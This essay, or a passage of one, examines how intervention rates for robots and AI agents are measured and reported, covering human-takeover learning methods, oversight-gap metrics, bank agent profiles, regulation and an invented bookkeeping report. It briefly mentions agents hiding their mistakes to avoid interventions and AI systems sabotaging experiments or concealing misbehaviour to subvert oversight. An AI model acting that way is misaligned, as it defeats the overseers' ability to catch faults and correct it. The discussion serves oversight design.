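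Amin and colleagues don't rely heavily on that assumption. They write that taking over from the robot is disruptive, that even experts do it with uneven quality, and that corrections help with big mistakes but not with subtler qualities such as speed. To learn to assemble cardboard boxes, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds, and its throughput doubled. It learned to fold T-shirts and shorts from 300 attempts per round with no corrections, so the intervention rate during that training would have been zero however badly it folded.

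The finished model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except folding varied laundry. The main results are success rates and completed tasks per hour, not interventions. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Even if nobody intervened during that run, the true rate could be as high as one intervention every 4.3 hours, by the rule of three.

In 2026, several groups questioned what a takeover means. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through 24 training runs. The robot's actions were hardly worse at the moment of a takeover than at other times. People stepped in after it had made no progress for a while, and their corrections were worse than their demonstrations. The timing of the takeovers contradicts RLIF's theoretical model, in which a single bad action triggers a takeover. RLIF may still work,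 since discounting spreads some of the penalty over earlier steps, but its guarantee doesn't cover people who behave this way.

Q-OIL does nearly the opposite of RLIF. It gives the robot a bonus for the steps the person takes during a correction, so that the robot explores in that direction. If this bonus counted toward the value of earlier steps, the robot would learn to get into trouble to be rescued. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore keep two sets of value estimates and calculate the value of later steps only from the set without the bonus. The bonus fades as takeovers become rare. Success was 10% to 50% higher than with competing methods.

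Other groups try to learn more from each correction. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections to predict how a person would change a proposed movement, and in which directions people's corrections are consistent. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model to suggest, from the scene around the takeover, why the person stepped in, so that the robot can apply the lesson to other objects and rooms. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates part of the supervision with software that detects when the robot's chance of success is steadily falling and starts a recovery. *ARMADA* (2025) combined automatic failure detection with human control of several robots.

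| System | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| BEE | 91.2% success on four tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods | Lowest rate on all three real tasks |
| OopsieRecover | 61.0% average progress on real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method | 5 to 8 corrections per task |
| UniIntervene | 8.6% higher success than HIL-SERL on five real tasks | 57% lower rate than HIL-SERL |
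| ARMADA | – | Rate down 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius |

The last column mixes several kinds of measurement. ARMADA's figure had more room to fall than Sirius's because ARMADA needed more help in the first round. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a successor to UniIntervene, counts only the steps that a person controls, so it leaves out rescues by the software. The count for Reboot similarly left out the calls that its AI delegator answered.

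### Why teaching and measuring conflict

An operator training a robot should step in early and often, but one measuring its reliability should wait to see whether it recovers. Suppose a robot fumbles ten times an hour and would recover from seven of those fumbles on its own. An operator who demonstrates a better grip each time records ten interventions an hour, while one who waits records three. If the same operator gradually shifts from demonstrating to waiting during training, the intervention rate drops by 70% even though the robot has not improved.

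HIL-SERL instructs operators to intervene often at first and gradually less as the robot succeeds more. The decline in interventions therefore partly reflects the operator's schedule, although the 100 trials without help show that the robot also improved.

The length of each correction also matters. Luo and colleagues report that their operators gave long corrections early in training and short ones later. If ten takeovers shrink from 20 seconds each to 5, the share of time under human control falls by about three quarters, even though the operator intervenes just as often.

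Most of these methods also treat the absence of an intervention as approval. HG-DAgger learns nothing from a fault that nobody corrects, Sirius may copy it, and RLIF gives it the highest reward. If the supervisor overlooks the same fault every time, the intervention rate falls to zero while the fault remains, and the next round of training reinforces it. This can happen without the robot learning to hide its mistakes, as software agents may do under a penalty for interventions.

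Takeovers also make it harder to know how the robot would perform alone. When a person catches a slipping cup, nobody finds out whether the robot would have caught it. She then returns the robot to a familiar position, so it gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. A robot may perform very well with human help and still fail alone, as HG-DAgger did in 43 of 100 attempts at the ring task. Luo and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger's success rate during training is probably inflated, because frequent takeovers rescued attempts that would have failed.

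Finally, an intervention rate measured during training applies to earlier versions of the policy, because the policy changes with every update. UniIntervene's intervention rate comes from its training runs, while its success rate comes from 20 attempts per task afterwards, so the two figures apply to different versions of the policy.

### What a clean measurement needs

The first step is to stop training and test a fixed policy. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another method for learning from corrections, evaluates its final policies without human help. This gives a success rate but no intervention rate. To measure an intervention rate, the robot has to work with a supervisor who isn't trying to teach it.

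The supervisor also needs a rule for when to step in. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a good procedure, in which a robot repeats a fixed task for a set time, typically an hour. An intervention is recorded if the robot exceeds the time limit for one cycle or the operator has to abort the run. The time limit removes most of the supervisor's discretion and prevents her from rescuing the robot early. But an hour is short, so even a run with no interventions shows only that the true rate is below three per hour. The time limit also doesn't catch a robot that finishes on time but does the job badly, so somebody has to inspect the results.

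When software decides when a robot should ask for help, the software's settings should be reported with the intervention rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, defines this rate as the average share of time steps with an active intervention and notes that the rate depends heavily on the threshold at which the robot asks for help. The survey recommends publishing the rate together with details of the detector and the data used to calibrate it.

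Researchers should also report the same policy's success with and without help, as Hoque and colleagues did, and include failed attempts when they count interventions. To find out how many takeovers were unnecessary, they could pick some attempts at random and have the supervisor step in only to prevent damage or injury. The ordinary intervention rate understates the robot's reliability if it recovers alone in most of those attempts, and overstates it if the robot finishes with faults that nobody would have stopped.

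## Proposals for reporting rates as unsupervised work grows longer

An operator can watch a robot repeat one task for an hour and record every time it needs help, but when a coding agent works through the night unwatched, its supervisor usually steps in only after reading the result the next morning.

Such long runs are increasingly feasible. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, recounts that METR's 50% time horizon rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. By November it had reached about a working week. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) says he typically runs five to ten agents at once and delegates some tasks to them completely, as long as he is clear about when they should stop.

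Long runs leave fewer chances to intervene. Over 400 hours of work, an agent that stops every 45 seconds gives its supervisor 32,000 chances to correct it, while one that stops every eight hours gives 50. Corrections also come later. An agent that misreads the request in the first ten minutes may waste the rest of an eight-hour run, but the log will contain only one intervention.

### Measures that engineering teams already use

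Some software companies adopted the idea directly from self-driving cars. Weichel (2025) applied it to coding agents in *Time between disengagements*, where it means the time an agent works before it needs human input. His company, Gitpod (now Ona), sells tools for running such agents. He wrote that extending this time from seconds to minutes to hours was Gitpod's "own product development benchmark", but he published no measurements.

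Longer intervals between human interventions raise productivity only if the agent's work is right. Weichel expects longer intervals to translate directly into higher productivity, but an agent can also spend four hours on the wrong problem without anyone intervening.

Thoughtworks' *Measuring collaboration quality with coding agents* recommends measures that depend more on results, including how often a team accepts the agent's first attempt, how many rounds a task takes, and how much code needs rework after the team merges it into the project. Rework is especially useful for long runs because it can reveal faults that the reviewer missed. Thoughtworks advises tracking these figures for teams, not individuals.

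### Tracking agents inside AI companies

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for AI companies that use agents to develop more AI. Several of the researchers work at GovAI, an organization that studies AI governance. None of the 14 is an intervention rate. The researchers are more interested in the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Four of the measures bear directly on this gap:

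- *Researchers' time.* Software sorts what researchers do on their screens into activities, such as writing code, directing an agent or reviewing its output.
- *Faults that escaped review.* For a random sample of the agents' output, the company records what review each item received, what defects it had, how severe they were and when someone found them.
- *Permissions.* The company lists what agents may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run.
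- *Subversion.* The company counts incidents in which an AI system tried to undermine the work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehavior.

They also suggest instructing an agent to sabotage work in a test environment and measuring how often the company's safeguards catch the sabotage. This resembles planting faults for a supervisor to find, but it tests the whole oversight system.

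The count of escaped faults is the best complement to an intervention rate, because it covers what the supervisor missed. It also takes the most effort of the four. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a fault in, say, an analysis of an experiment, and track which parts an AI wrote. A permission list is much easier to compile, but Chan and colleagues point out that a required approval may be perfunctory in practice.

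Governments would receive only some of this information, in confidence and perhaps as totals for the whole industry. The candidates are subversion incidents, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and two measures of computing use and spending. Escaped faults are not on the list. A government could therefore learn that a company had detected three attempts at subversion but not how much its reviewers usually miss, so it could not tell whether three was a low number.

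Chan and colleagues do not specify a reporting interval. They acknowledge that many of the measures would show a problem only after it had developed, and that companies might understate their use of AI for fear of government intervention. As a remedy, they propose that independent organizations check or collect the figures.

### Reliability profiles for banks

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks and other financial firms write a profile of each agent they deploy. The profile states how autonomously the agent works, the setting it works in, the actions it may take and the controls that contain it. The September draft has links to MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks.

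If a bank claims that a person approves every important action, it needs evidence that the approvals are genuine. The evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how many planted errors they catch. Software blocks the planted errors before they can do harm. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

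A bank therefore could not present a 1% rejection rate as a sign that its agent is reliable if its reviewers approved proposals within two seconds.

The next tier covers agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when they are uncertain. For these, the bank measures whether the agent asks at the right moments, how quickly someone responds, what the agent does in the meantime, and how long that person takes to gain competent control. The last measure suits long runs. If a payments agent stops after six hours, its supervisor may reply within a minute but need another forty minutes to understand what it has done.

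Profiles come in three levels of assurance. At the first level, the bank compiles its own documents and settings. At the second, it tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. In the examples, a profile is valid for one month or until a material change to the agent or its controls, whichever comes first.

A month is usually too short to show that an intervention rate is very low, so a monthly profile has to rely mainly on tests. Hsu and colleagues also leave open which patterns in an approval log indicate careful review, and whether catching planted errors predicts how people handle unusual cases in real work.

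### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that work more independently. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its output, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. An organization could set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before it leaves a trial, and afterward report and analyze incidents, as safety-critical industries do.

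The scores come from repeated tests, so they don't depend on a supervisor noticing mistakes. This helps when measuring highly autonomous agents, whose intervention rates are low partly because nobody is watching. Rabanser and colleagues warn, however, that companies could game the scores or use them to justify deploying an agent too early.

The proposals differ in who reports and who reads the results:

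| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtworks | Engineering teams | First attempts accepted, rounds per task, rework | The team | Not fixed |
| Chan and colleagues | AI companies | Review time, escaped faults, permissions, subversion | Mostly internal, with some measures for governments | Not fixed |
| Hsu and colleagues | Financial firms | Approval times, edits, rejections, planted errors, handovers | Boards, business partners, financial regulators | Monthly in the examples, and after material changes |
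| Rabanser and colleagues | Organizations that deploy agents | Test scores and incidents | Those who decide on deployment and compliance | Before deployment, with later retests |

### Whether to mandate human involvement

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it was "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". It said that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that policymakers should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

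Anthropic's later experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, is good evidence against such a rule. It is weaker evidence for the alternative, because it didn't test how well people monitor an agent that runs without approval prompts. Anthropic also benefits when customers interrupt its agents less. It reports that business users who adopted automatic approval completed about 25% more pull requests.

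Mitchell and colleagues are more critical of developers. They argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents harms effective oversight, and that the burden falls almost entirely on users. They say developers should add friction at strategic points and design displays that help supervisors regain their understanding of the situation, including after the agent has finished.

Both sides agree that putting a person in the approval chain is not enough, but they differ over how much developers must do to make supervision work. Anthropic's standard includes no number, so a company could claim to meet it by adding a stop button. Reporting a supervisor's catch rate and her time to competent control would make that claim testable. A law requiring companies to report these figures would still let them choose how people supervise, so it would be compatible with most of Anthropic's argument.

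A mandate could also require approval only for irreversible tool calls, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8% of the tool calls by its customers' agents, so the rule would produce about eight approval prompts per 1,000 calls, although someone would have to identify the irreversible ones reliably.

### What the law requires

No law or standard in force in December 2026 appears to require companies to report how often people intervene in AI agents' work. The closest equivalent is California's new rules for self-driving cars, which still require companies to count takeovers after a system failure.

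*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act does not formally define an agent, though its general rules can apply to one. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the article for assuming that overseers can follow a system's behavior in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026).

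The Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this duty's scope is uncertain because it depends on how regulators interpret one definition. A disaster that a supervisor prevented would probably not have to be reported.

California requires large AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but it doesn't require them to report an intervention rate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed another California law, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in the fall (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). Employers who rely primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone must have a person "corroborate" its output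 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A person who corroborates every output might satisfy that rule, just as a user can approve every prompt.

Federal rules in the United States are no further along. Senator Mark Warner released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft in June (Goodman, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, 2026). Banking regulators excluded agents from their guidance on model risk in April. Hsu and colleagues found the same gap in the main voluntary frameworks. The risk framework from the US standards agency NIST has no metrics or thresholds, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI but does not cover how any particular agent behaves.

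### A minimal report

A useful report could fit on one page. The company that builds or runs the agent would usually have to file it, because the developer of the underlying model may lack the data. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to group requests from a customer's agent into sessions.

In an invented report on a bookkeeping agent, an intervention is any event in which a person, regardless of employer, stops, refuses, corrects or redoes the agent's work. Answering the agent's questions doesn't count. Exposure is the agent's running time, excluding time spent waiting for people. A long run is one whose work would take a bookkeeper more than a day.

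| | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,200 runs, 6,000 hours | 1,200 runs, 6,000 hours |
| Task mix | 900 short runs, 300 long | 900 short runs, 300 long |
| Interventions | 240 (90 on short runs, 150 on long) | 160 (60 on short runs, 100 on long) |
| Hours per intervention | 25 | 37.5 |
| Interventions that corrected a fault | 180 | 120 |
| Severity of those faults | 150 minor, 27 serious, 3 irreversible | 95 minor, 22 serious, 3 irreversible |
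| Planted faults caught | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Faults found later, in an audit of 120 finished runs | 10 (2 serious) | 17 (5 serious) |

Judged by its intervention rate alone, the agent improved a great deal, since it worked 50% longer between interventions on the same mix of tasks. The catch rate suggests otherwise:

July–September: 180 ÷ 0.6 = 300 faults, of which supervisors missed 120

October–December: 120 ÷ 0.4 = 300 faults, of which supervisors missed 180

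The agent probably made about as many faults as before, and 60 more of them reached customers. Audits of a tenth of the runs also suggest that missed faults rose, from about 100 in the first quarter to 170 in the second. If the audits had found several times as many faults as the catch rate predicted, it would probably have meant that the planted faults were too easy to spot.

With 100 planted faults, the true catch rate in the second quarter could be from 31% to 50%, which puts the total number of faults between about 240 and 390. The agent may have improved a little or become somewhat worse. Three irreversible faults per quarter are too few to show a trend, so the company should describe each one.

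Outsiders would still need access to the raw logs, because a company could choose a lenient auditor. A small developer that can't afford to plant 100 faults and recheck 120 runs every quarter could plant fewer faults and report over a longer period, starting a new count after each major change to the agent.
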